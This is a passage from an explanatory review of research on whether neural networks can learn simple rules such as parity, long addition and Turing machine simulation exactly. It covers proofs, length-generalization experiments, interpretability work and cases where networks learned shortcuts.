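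Papazov and Flammarion show that a rough upper bound on the time each computation took is also enough. A robot could estimate this bound by timing how long a machine takes to answer.

Traces remove the obstacle in a different way. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. A trace shows the learner each symbol the machine reads or writes and each move it makes along the tape, but not its internal state. Papazov and Flammarion compare this to a student who watches a teacher write on a blackboard without access to the teacher's brain. The learner can check any candidate table by running it alongside the trace to see whether it makes the same moves. This check always finishes, so the learner can keep trying tables until one fits.

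The guarantee is of little practical use by itself, because such a search takes more than exponential time in the size of the table. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that no computable formula can give, from a description of the machine, how much trace data is enough to identify what it does. This is because a line of the table may come into use only after an extremely long computation.

### Subset parity

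Gold's model leaves out how long learning takes. Some rules are easy to learn with the right algorithm but practically impossible to learn with gradient descent. The standard example is *subset parity*. The learner gets random strings of d bits, each labelled by whether the number of 1s at a fixed set of secret positions is odd. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, finds the secret positions from a number of examples proportional to d, in about d^3 steps (Kim and Suzuki, 2024, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*).

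Gradient descent needs small improvements to follow, and subset parity has none. A guess that leaves out just one of 50 secret positions is right on exactly half of all strings, because the missing bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) limits how much the gradient can depend on the secret subset. For fixed network weights, the gradient's variance across possible subsets is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of bits and G depends on how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 100 bits, the gradients for two subsets typically differ by around 10^−15 of G. Rounding and the random choice of examples have a far larger effect, so the gradient contains practically no information about the secret subset. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning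 through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a network did no better than guessing once the strings were 30 bits long.

Neural networks can learn parity under some conditions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent fails on random subsets when each update averages over a large batch of examples and contains some noise. They also prove that training on one example at a time can learn any rule that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parity, if the network starts from specially constructed weights. Those weights in effect contain a program for another learning algorithm, which the training then runs. Practical networks start from random weights, and Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from such a start does fail on rules like parity. However, gradient descent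 can find the secret positions efficiently if their number stays fixed while the strings get longer. Kim and Suzuki add that the usual proof of failure allows for the most harmful kind of errors in the gradient.

Intermediate steps make the problem much easier. Kim and Suzuki put the secret positions into pairs, take the parity of each pair, pair up the results, and continue until a single answer remains. Eight secret positions give seven small parities, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. A one-layer transformer has to produce all of them in order, and the loss counts errors at every step. If the correct earlier results are supplied during training, the transformer learns the rule in a single gradient update. At each step it only has to find which two earlier values to combine. There are 4,950 ways to pick a pair from 100 bits, compared with about 10^30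 subsets. If it gets extra data for checking the steps, the transformer can also learn while building on its own earlier results, in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically.

This method gives the network a lot of help. Kim and Suzuki built in the operation that combines two bits, so the network only had to learn which bits to combine. Whoever writes out the intermediate parities must also already know the secret subset, so the method can't be used to discover an unknown rule. That isn't a drawback for addition, where the teacher knows the rule and can write down every carry.

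### Exact addition in very wide networks

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that, with enough help of this kind, gradient descent can learn to add without error. The proof uses networks with a single hidden layer of infinitely many units. The infinite width simplifies the mathematics because a formula based on the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of similarity between inputs, then describes the result of training. A trained network's output on a new input still depends on its random starting weights, but it follows a normal distribution whose mean can be calculated from the training examples.

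Each training example describes a small local operation, such as what to write and what to carry when both bits in a column are 1, rather than a whole sum. Forty examples are enough for adding two 10-bit numbers, which can be paired in about a million ways. To carry out an addition, a loop outside the network feeds it the current bits and carries, rounds each output to 0 or 1, and feeds the result back in, for up to 20 rounds.

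During an addition, the input matches several training examples at once, one for each active part of the calculation. These examples push the output bits towards their correct values, but other examples can interfere. For addition, Back de Luca and colleagues prove that at most one example interferes with any output bit that should be 1, and it would take at least four to cancel the correct signal.

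A single network may still go wrong because of its random starting weights, so the method averages the outputs of many separately trained networks before rounding. With enough networks, the ensemble is right on every input with any chosen probability below 100%. The number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The same approach works for multiplication and for a simple type of instruction from which a programmer can build any computation.

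The proof assumes that the encoded training examples are orthogonal, meaning that no two overlap, and that the training data spells out every instruction. It applies only to numbers of a fixed length, and longer ones require retraining. Back de Luca and colleagues also trained networks with 50,000 hidden units each on the simpler task of rearranging bits.

The result fits well with the lower bounds of György and colleagues. Gradient descent can learn a rule exactly, but here a teacher had already broken the rule into steps, and the network had to learn to apply them without interference between them. Back de Luca and colleagues leave for future work whether the network could have found the steps from finished sums.

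### Does general intelligence need exact learning?

György and colleagues conclude from their theory that a generally intelligent system must be able to reason deductively, that deduction allows no mistakes, and that training for good average performance won't produce this error-free reasoning. They cite failures by language models released up to early 2025 on easy problems in arithmetic, logic and planning. They acknowledge that newer models often avoid the reported failures, but say people keep finding new ones of the same sort.

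One objection György and colleagues discuss is that current methods are working. Developers find weaknesses, add data and retrain, and this might eventually produce a teaching set by trial and error, or at least remove every mistake that matters in practice. The researchers accept that this could happen, but they think even rare mistakes become a safety concern as AI systems get more freedom to act, and that progress would be faster if developers stated the goal openly.

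Another objection is that nobody could verify success, because there are too many inputs to test and problems in ordinary language are even harder to check. György and colleagues hope that formal verification and research into how networks work internally will help. They add that a better training method is worth having even if nobody can prove that it has succeeded in a particular case.

The most serious alternative is to have ordinary software apply the exact rules. In systems such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, a network suggests where to search and conventional code enforces the rules. A bad suggestion makes the search take longer, but the code still doesn't accept an illegal move. György and colleagues answer that this requires a problem in symbolic form. If the problem is in ordinary language, a learned system has to translate it, and if it translates wrongly, the software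 correctly solves the wrong problem. They cite a system for translating mathematics into formal statements that was right on 76% of familiar kinds of problem and 46% of unfamiliar ones.

This reply shows that some learned part of the system must be reliable, but not that this part must be exact. Everyday language is rarely fully specific, so a translation may not have a single right answer that a system could learn exactly. Their theorems don't show that exact learning is necessary either. They prove that random examples can't teach certain rules exactly, but not that general intelligence requires a system to learn such rules in its own weights. A system can use a calculator for arithmetic, for example, without learning the exact rules itself.

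In 2026, Papazov and colleagues responded to the call for exact learning by training small networks on traces with the internal states hidden. They extracted controllers from these networks and proved them correct for arithmetic and for simulating any Turing machine. The work supports the claim that gradient descent can lead to exact rules, but because the networks read symbols from a grid, it does not address translating from ordinary language.

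## Have any networks learned simple rules exactly?

Several small networks trained on short examples have handled inputs hundreds or thousands of times longer with no known errors, and some have been proved correct on every input. These networks had help beyond questions and answers, either from training on execution traces or from having part of the rule built into their design.

Column addition works for numbers of any length, so a network that has learned it should be able to add numbers longer than any in its training data. Researchers call this ability *length generalization*. A network that lacks it hasn't learned the rule exactly, but success at one length is only weak evidence that a network has.

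### Recursive programs

The earliest proofs came from *neural programmer-interpreters*, recurrent networks that carry out a task by calling subprograms from a fixed library. At each step, the network receives a view of its surroundings and is told which subprogram is running. It then either calls another subprogram or returns to the one that made the call.

In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song trained these networks on recursive programs, in which a subprogram can call itself on a smaller part of the problem. An addition program, for example, can add one column and then call itself on the remaining columns. Each call starts with a fresh memory, and only a limited number of situations can arise in it. A checker can test them all, and if the network acts correctly in each one, it will be correct on inputs of any length.

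According to Papazov and colleagues, the addition network trained on 200 traces with numbers of at most three digits and could then add 5,000-digit numbers. Cai and colleagues proved that their networks were correct on every input for addition and for several sorting methods. But someone had to divide each problem into subprograms and mark every call and return in the training traces, so the networks only had to learn when to use each subprogram.

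### Transformers and longer inputs

A transformer needs a way to tell positions apart, and often does this by learning a separate vector for each position in the text. If the training examples never reach the fortieth position, its vector stays untrained. Longer numbers also shift the digits, so the tens digit of the second number, for example, is no longer where the network learned to find it.

Reversing the digits, which Papailiopoulos's contest allows, lets the network work out the carries in order. Other methods help the network line up the columns. Position coupling, for example, gives all digits with the same place value the same position label, so the network can match tens with tens however long the numbers are.

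According to Papazov and colleagues, such methods let transformers handle numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, though accuracy falls as the numbers grow. One transformer trained on numbers of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit additions right. Others trained on multiplications of up to 10 by 10 digits had a median accuracy of at least 79% on problems of up to 20 by 15 digits. These results are good by the field's standards but far from exact learning.

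Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, examined how such failures arise in a tiny one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums cover every case of the column rule, since there are only 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. A network that had learned that rule would have everything it needed to add three-digit numbers.

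The network got 92% of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani added a zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy on the same sums fell to 0.08%. Different position encodings helped the network get more individual characters right, but it still got almost no complete answers right. Accuracy rose to 44% only when the training data included sums in the longer layout.

Even then, the network failed on almost all genuine three-digit sums. In a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit of the answer is the final carry, so it is always 0 or 1, and the network had learned to treat that position as a carry marker. This shortcut always worked in training, but it fails for 241+320, where the hundreds digit is 5. Shintani added examples to correct it, which exposed another problem. The network got the upper digits right but the lower ones wrong. The last repair, on a slightly larger network,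 raised accuracy on the hardest group of sums from 66% to 82%.

These transformers are far smaller than any in practical use, and larger ones may fail differently. But the experiment shows that a network can be trained on every case of a local rule and still not learn to apply it in a new place.

### Which rules should extend

On some tasks, transformers succeed on inputs longer than those they were trained on. An earlier conjecture held that this tends to happen when a simple program in the language RASP-L can solve the task. RASP-L allows only operations that a transformer can easily carry out, and it restricts how a program may use positions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this conjecture for an idealized kind of training.

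For each length n, the idealized procedure considers every transformer with room for n tokens that is right on all inputs up to length n/2. It then picks one that is close to the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. For a certain class of rules, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs up to length n.

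The class contains the rules that a single transformer-like computation can express for inputs of every length, with limited use of position. The computation may use a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, and relations between nearby tokens, such as which one came just before. Because complexity is limited, there are only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the procedure rejects that algorithm once the training data is long enough to include the input.

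Huang and colleagues show that particular tasks belong to the class by writing programs for them in C-RASP, a language based on counting how often something has occurred so far. They report that the theory correctly predicted success and failure in experiments on a range of tasks. Transformers are known to have difficulty copying a string that contains repeated parts. A transformer can find its place by looking for the last few symbols it copied, but in such a string those symbols may occur more than once.

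*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what such transformers can do. Its guarantees still assume an idealized form of learning that searches through all transformers for the simplest one that fits, which actual training doesn't do. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and it applies to a series of transformers, each with more room than the last, not to a single network that works at every length. It can help researchers predict which tasks will extend to longer inputs, but it can't prove that a trained network follows a rule exactly.

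### How a recurrent network can stop memorizing

A recurrent network uses the same update at every step, so it needs no new position vectors for a longer input. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studied one trained to classify strings by whether they had an odd or even number of 1s. Unlike the subset parity problem that gradient descent fails to learn, this task has no secret positions to find. The network learned it from all strings of up to ten symbols, and in one test such a network still gave the right answers on strings of 10,000.

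The rule needs only two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. A device with a finite number of states and a fixed table of moves between them is called a *finite automaton*. To see whether the network had become one, van Rossem and Saxe recorded its hidden states throughout training and traced which state each symbol led to.

At first the network memorized the training strings. Each string led to its own hidden state, and the states formed a branching tree with no way to continue beyond the longest branches. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every symbol led from one existing state to another, which determined the network's behaviour for strings of any length. The error on longer strings dropped suddenly at all lengths at once.

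Hidden states merge because of the way gradient descent reduces errors. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two strings require the same outputs and the network already gets one of them right, moving the second string's hidden state closer to the first string's reduces the error on the second. For example, the strings 0 and 11 both have an even number of 1s, so they need the same answer whatever comes next. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in every pair had the same future outputs.

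Van Rossem and Saxe's mathematical model predicts merging only if the network has enough training data and starts with small enough weights. Their experiments showed a sharp boundary between networks that fitted the training strings but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols, and networks that got the 100-symbol strings right.

It is less clear how a transformer could do this, because it has no single state that it updates from one symbol to the next. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a transformer on a subtraction task, its attention patterns merged but its hidden states showed no clear sign of merging. They also cite earlier work in which transformers failed to generalise parity to strings of arbitrary length.

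A recurrent network is limited instead by its fixed-size memory. That memory is large enough for parity or a carry, but not for the intermediate results of a 1,000-digit multiplication, which people write down on paper.

### A controller with unlimited paper

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov and colleagues gave small recurrent networks an infinite two-dimensional grid to write on. Each cell contains a symbol or is blank. At each step, the network sees one cell, writes a symbol in it, and then either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops.

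The main type of controller is very simple. Let xₜ be the symbol it reads at step t and hₜ its hidden state, a vector of d numbers. The updates are

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁,

ŝₜ = B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁,

m̂ₜ = C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁.

The controller has three matrices for each symbol and uses the three that belong to the symbol it reads. A[xₜ] produces the new hidden state, B[xₜ] scores each symbol the controller could write, and C[xₜ] scores each possible move. The controller then writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. If the hidden state has d entries, with a single 1 and the rest zeros, a suitable matrix can shift the 1 to another position, so the controller can imitate any finite automaton with d states.

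The training data came from expert programs that Papazov and colleagues wrote by hand. The addition program takes the last digit of the right-hand number, erases it and carries it left across the grid to a marker. It adds the digit to the one above the marker, deals with any further carries, moves the marker one column to the left, and starts again. As in Papazov and Flammarion's theory, the traces leave out the program's internal state. A trace might show the program moving left over blank cells without showing whether it is carrying a 0 or a 1. The controller has to learn to track that state itself. Training uses squared error to fit the controller's scores to the expert's next action.

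For each task, the team tried nine training schedules. The table shows how many produced a controller that passed every test at the maximum length.

| Task | Weights | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Maximum test length | Successful schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
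| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Each test used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777…7 and 444…4. The tests included repeated digits because the Neural GPU, an earlier network that did impressively on random sums, had failed on such inputs. The network had to match every one of the expert's actions. Because the expert moves back and forth across the grid for each digit, adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes 50,070,010 steps.

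In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), the same three researchers had reached 3,850 digits for binary addition and 2,450 for decimal. Their multiplication controllers reached 600 binary and 180 decimal digits. Longer tests didn't fit in their hardware's memory, and they had no proof that the controllers were correct.

Two other kinds of recurrent network also reached the maximum lengths in binary addition and multiplication, so the result doesn't depend on these particular equations. The grid, the traces and the network's ability to keep track of a state seem to matter more.

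The team also trained a controller to act as a general-purpose computer. The grid contained a description of a Turing machine and its input, and the controller had to look up each instruction and carry it out. It could leave three movable bookmarks on the grid and jump back to them. The controller had 4,335 weights and trained on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those programs and five new ones correctly on inputs of 500 symbols, including one run of more than 15 million steps. To run a new program, it needed only a new description on the grid, with no change to its weights.

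### Where the training failed

Testing only on random numbers would have missed many of the unsuccessful runs. All nine schedules for binary addition produced controllers that passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four of those controllers failed on repeated digits. More training didn't always help. One controller could handle structured sums of 2,630 digits after 200,000 updates but only 1,062 digits after 300,000, then reached 5,000 by 400,000.

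Papazov and colleagues also tried a variant whose matrices contain probabilities, which makes the trained controller easier to read. It worked for binary arithmetic and running Turing machines, although only two of nine set-ups passed all ten Turing machine tasks. It couldn't fit even very small training sets for decimal arithmetic, because the probabilities quickly settled near 0 or 1, after which the gradient was too small for learning to continue.

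The networks' success is also partly unexplained, because the traces did not determine the rule. The team constructed a faulty addition controller that matches the expert on every pair of numbers up to the training length but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, compared with the expert's 11. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent this faulty rule, but most of those still passed all the tests at 5,000 digits. Gradient descent seems to favour the rule that also works on longer numbers, at least with these starting weights, but nobody has yet explained why or established how far this can be relied on.

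### From a trained network to a proof

Getting ten random pairs right rules out only failure rates above about a quarter, and testing longer inputs would not settle whether the rule was learned exactly. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two arbitrary grid controllers and return an input length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs.

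Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Two controllers could both simulate the same program for one step per input symbol and behave identically unless the program stops within that time, in which case their last actions differ. They would agree on all inputs only if the program runs forever, so we could use a guaranteed test length to determine whether it does.

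A proof therefore has to use the structure of the particular controller. The team first extracts a small automaton from the trained network by running it on a sample of inputs, collecting its hidden states, and treating states that lie close together as one. If two states in the same group respond differently to the same symbol, the team halves the distance that counts as close and starts again. For binary addition, 100 inputs gave an automaton with 22 states, and for decimal multiplication, 2,000 inputs gave one with 182.

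For the probability version, they instead keep training with a growing penalty on uncertainty until almost all the probability in each column of a matrix is on one entry. They then take the largest entry in each column as the controller's next state or action.

Next, they compare the automaton with the expert program. They divide the expert's work into phases, such as "carry a 1 left to the marker", and pair each phase with one or more states of the automaton. For every symbol that can turn up in a phase, a program checks that both write the same symbol, make the same move and continue to a matching phase. Binary addition takes 50 such checks, and decimal multiplication 1,509. They then prove mathematically that the phases cover everything that can happen on a valid input. The automaton and the expert program start in matching phases and each step preserves the match, so the two agree at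 every step, however long the numbers are.

The team gives eight proofs of this kind, which cover all four arithmetic tasks and the simulation of Turing machines. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated the proofs, and the team checked the arguments.

These proofs are about the extracted automata. They apply to the neural networks themselves only under an assumption that Papazov and colleagues support with experiments but don't prove. For the main type of controller, the assumption is that no further run of the network would change the extracted automaton. The evidence for this varies by task. In binary addition, the automaton stopped changing at the 4th of 100 sample runs. In decimal multiplication, it kept changing until the 1,870th of 2,000, so only the last 130 runs suggest that it is complete.

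In the probability version, the hidden state must stay close to a single 1 among zeros throughout every run. Let ε be the largest total deviation from that state, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead that the right action has over the next-highest-scoring action when the hidden state is exact. If ε + 2ρ < μ, the network always takes the right action. After the extra training, the runner-up probabilities were about one in ten million, but a run can last tens of millions of steps, and small deviations might build up.

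This is the strongest evidence so far that gradient descent can lead to an exact rule. Anyone who needed a guaranteed adder could use the extracted automaton instead of the network, or simply use the expert program, which had to exist before training. The work shows that a network can recover a known procedure from a record of the procedure's visible steps.

### A transformer that counts brackets

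Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built more of the procedure into the network and needed no traces. Their transformer evaluates fully bracketed expressions, such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). It counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, evaluates each one, and puts the results back into the expression. It applies the same layer repeatedly until no brackets are left. The example becomes (1 and 1) after the first pass and 1 after the second.

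The version for true-or-false logic has 280 weights. Ito and colleagues first set the weights by hand and proved that the network gives the right answer for every correctly bracketed expression. They then trained networks of the same design from random weights, using expressions with one or two levels of nesting. Nine of ten training runs succeeded for logic, nine of ten for operations on lists of digits, and all ten for arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. The successful networks made no errors on expressions with 3 to 30 levels, some of which were tens of thousands of tokens long.

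The brackets alone didn't make the task easy. After the same training, more standard looped transformers, which also reuse one set of weights, were at least 98% accurate on logic with two levels of nesting. With three levels, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

The proof covers the weights the researchers set by hand. Training produced the same weights for counting brackets but often different ones for attention, so the direct evidence for the trained networks is a test of 2,800 expressions per task. By the rule of three, their error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. The logic task has only ten possible innermost expressions, and checking a trained network on all ten might provide most of a proof, as a similar check did for the recursive programs of 2017.

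The design also limits what the network can learn. It can't work out the structure of an expression without brackets, and Ito and colleagues say it doesn't directly support long addition with carries. Their result shows how little training a network can need once its designers have supplied the right sequence of operations. It is weaker evidence that a network can discover such a sequence itself.

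### Understanding a network from its weights

Proofs of this kind need an exact description of the right behaviour and a network that follows it. When a network is only mostly right, researchers can instead try to work out from its weights what it does and how often it fails. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases for this. Its networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

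ARC regards a network as explained when someone can work out its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. The smallest network it discusses has ten weights and picks out the second-largest number in a list of two, which is the smaller one. In effect, the network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. For some inputs the two coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network is wrong when the numbers are almost the same. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. It also found weights that remove the error completely.

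ARC sets a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. Each fact about the weights that someone must check to confirm an explanation, and that could have turned out otherwise, adds to a total measured in bits. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the network. For the ten-weight network, the total comes to about 40 bits, more than half of them because the coefficients are nearly equal, and ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard.

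The method soon becomes impractical. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights and is 98.5% accurate on lists of three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten. The researchers found that one of its 16 hidden units roughly tracks the largest number so far, and that others track the largest number so far excluding one recent entry. This taught them enough to build a better network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But most of the remaining units are densely connected to one another, and the researchers couldn't deduce the original network's accuracy from what they knew.

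There is a complete proof for a decimal multiplication controller with 162,108 weights, while the AlgZoo network, with only 432, has been hard to explain. The controller reads one of a few symbols at each step, and its hidden states fall into separate groups that correspond to steps of a known program, so the proof can deal with the groups and ignore the individual weights. The AlgZoo network takes in arbitrary real numbers and is wrong about one time in twenty, so no exact program describes what it does. Whether a network has learned a discrete procedure seems to matter more here than its size, and a network that gives advice or writes stories seems unlikely to learn one.

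ARC's more practical goal is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as random testing could with the same amount of computing. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes this as an intermediate target toward complete understanding. Such estimates would be most valuable for rare failures, which random tests easily miss. For the 432-weight network, ARC would consider even matching random testing a major breakthrough.

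## Do simple rule tasks have hard cases?

One objection to studying simple rules is that they are too easy to teach anyone about reliability. One short procedure works for every addition. A sum with many carries takes more steps than a sum with none, but they are the same steps, so a network that has learned the procedure never meets an input that is harder in kind. Refund requests can be harder in kind, because the next customer may have a problem that nobody foresaw and that no earlier decision settles. If reliability on open-ended tasks is mostly a matter of handling exceptions, researchers can't learn much about it from addition, which has no exceptions.

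This is true of a network that already has the procedure. Training has to produce such a network first, though, and one that has learned a shortcut can look just the same until someone finds an input on which it fails. The phrase "hard case" also covers several different things:

- An input can be rare and have a different answer under the rule than under a shortcut. Two equal numbers are an example if a network has learned "greater than" instead of "at least".
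- An adversary can choose an input, or the text around it, to make a network fail.
- A situation can give a capable model a reason to break a rule that it is able to keep.
- People can disagree about the right answer, or need a lot of time to work it out.

By definition, an exact rule task has no disputed answers. The definition leaves room for all the other kinds.

### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, a network introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), seemed to have learned binary arithmetic perfectly. It writes the whole input into a grid of vectors, then repeatedly updates every cell from the cells around it, using the same weights everywhere. The number of updates grows with the length of the input, so longer numbers get more computation.

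The best Neural GPUs, trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without an error in any test. Technical limits prevented tests much beyond that length. A more conventional recurrent network with attention got 73% of 25-bit additions right and none of the 100-bit ones. The successful Neural GPUs came from a search over 729 training runs with different settings, and usually only a few of those runs worked at 2,000 bits.

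*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) extended the method to decimal numbers. Multiplication required a larger network, trained first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10. The networks correctly solved more than 99% of random problems far longer than those in training, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as a failure.

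The next tests used inputs with a very regular structure. One network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, giving an answer with a run of stray digits where there should have been only zeros. Single-digit numbers padded with zeros are among the easiest for a person to multiply, but the padding made one network fail on 38 of the 100 possible pairs.

Networks that started from different random weights failed on different padded inputs, so averaging several networks could remove these errors. Long carries were harder to fix, because every network failed when the chain of carries was long enough. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition and measured how long the chain had to be before each network was wrong more than half the time. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%. The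 best network reached 112. From this pattern, the researchers estimated that it would take about 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits.

Including sums with long carries in the training data usually taught the networks to handle carries of length 20, the longest possible with the 20-digit training numbers. The networks still failed on carries of length 30.

### Why random tests miss long carries

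When two random digits meet in a column, 45 of the 100 possible pairs add up to ten or more and produce a carry. Only 10 of the 100 pairs add up to exactly nine, which is what a column needs in order to pass on a carry that it would not have produced by itself. The longest possible chain in a 20-digit addition starts in the last column and passes through the other 19. Its probability is

0.45 × 0.1^19 = 0.45 × 10^−19,

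or about one in 2 × 10^19. A tester who ran a billion random additions per second would wait about 700 years, on average, to see one.

The same calculation explains the Neural GPU's good scores. About one in 2.4 million random 100-digit additions requires a carry to pass through eight or more columns. A network that failed only on those would still get more than 99.9999% of random additions right.

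Later improvements to the design made good average performance much more common. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) reports that all its trained models had an error rate below 1% on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. That is much better than picking a few lucky runs out of hundreds, but a model could fail on every long carry and still have an error rate just below 1%. Testers have to include inputs with long carries deliberately, as Papazov and colleagues did in 2026 with their repeated digits.

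### Forgetting one bit

Networks have also failed on a task even simpler than addition, and in less predictable ways. These failures are evidence against a reply that a defender of the objection could make, which is that addition has only a few kinds of hard case, such as long carries, that anyone who can add might guess and a careful tester can list.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests whether networks can remember a single bit. Each sequence is a list of instructions, and each instruction comes with a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" means the bit doesn't matter, and after "read" the network has to give the last bit written. For example, if the sequence is "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

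The researchers trained transformers on sequences of 256 instructions, about 80% of which were "ignore". The transformers could look perfect on new sequences of this kind. They were then tested on sparse sequences, where 98% of the instructions were "ignore" and the stored bit was often far back, and on dense ones, where only 10% were "ignore". The transformers made occasional errors on both. Long gaps can't fully explain the errors, because in a dense sequence the last write is usually only a few symbols away. The error rate also varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training order, and even within a single training run.

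An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, learned the task with a twentieth of the training data and made no errors in any of 100 runs. So the difficulty depends on the network as well as the task. A transformer has no memory to update, so it has to search the whole sequence for the most recent write every time.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. Larger networks and longer training helped somewhat. Penalties that made attention concentrate on fewer positions cut errors about tenfold, but a network with sharper attention could still attend strongly to the wrong write instruction. Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked best by far, and 6 of the 25 networks trained this way made no errors that the researchers could detect. This method requires knowing which kinds of sequence the training data lacks.

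Later work looked for the cause in the design of transformers. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) argues from theory that idealized transformers with ordinary attention and limited precision can't locate the most recent of several writes. *PaTH Attention* (2025) introduces a position encoding that depends on the tokens between two positions as well as the distance between them. In small one-layer transformers, this reduced the error rate on sparse sequences from 40.3% with a standard encoding to 0.0001%.

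Other evidence fits the objection better. Raju and Netrapalli argue that on long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, language models go wrong when small errors in attention add up and cross a threshold. Their formula predicts accuracy from the task's complexity and two other numbers, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It agreed well with the results of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though not all. Where the formula holds, any input can lead to failure if it is long enough, even if it isn't otherwise unusual.

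### Many shortcuts in one logic puzzle

Noise can't explain the results on SimpleLogic, a set of logic puzzles that György and colleagues later used in their experiments with traces. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the puzzles to test whether BERT, an early transformer language model, could learn to reason. Each puzzle contains between 5 and 30 adjectives and takes at most six steps of deduction to solve.

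The researchers set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step, and this version solved every puzzle. They then trained ordinary BERT on puzzles from two generators. The "rules first" generator picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The "answers first" generator decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every puzzle in the set, though with different frequencies.

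The table shows the percentage of correct answers for puzzles that need different numbers of steps.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
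| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified answers first | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

Training on puzzles from both generators solved the problem. But when the researchers changed one generator slightly, so that more statements could be proved in several ways, accuracy on the longest puzzles fell to 55%.

The network had learned to rely on statistical clues. For example, adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a statement is more likely to be provable when the puzzle has many rules. A network can therefore do better than guessing just by counting the rules. Zhang and colleagues could largely remove this clue by rebalancing the data, but they found other clues and argue that removing all of them together would take too much computation.

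So a rule that fits in a few lines can have many shortcuts, each of which fails on different inputs. These inputs can look ordinary, as in SimpleLogic, where models failed on puzzles that another reasonable generator produces more often. This is strong evidence against the claim that rule tasks offer only a few ways to go wrong, at least when models are trained on answers alone. When György and colleagues trained on execution traces, they almost closed the gap between generators.

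### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A program can check a sum no matter what text surrounds it, so researchers can make a rule task as confusing as ordinary language allows and still count every failure automatically.

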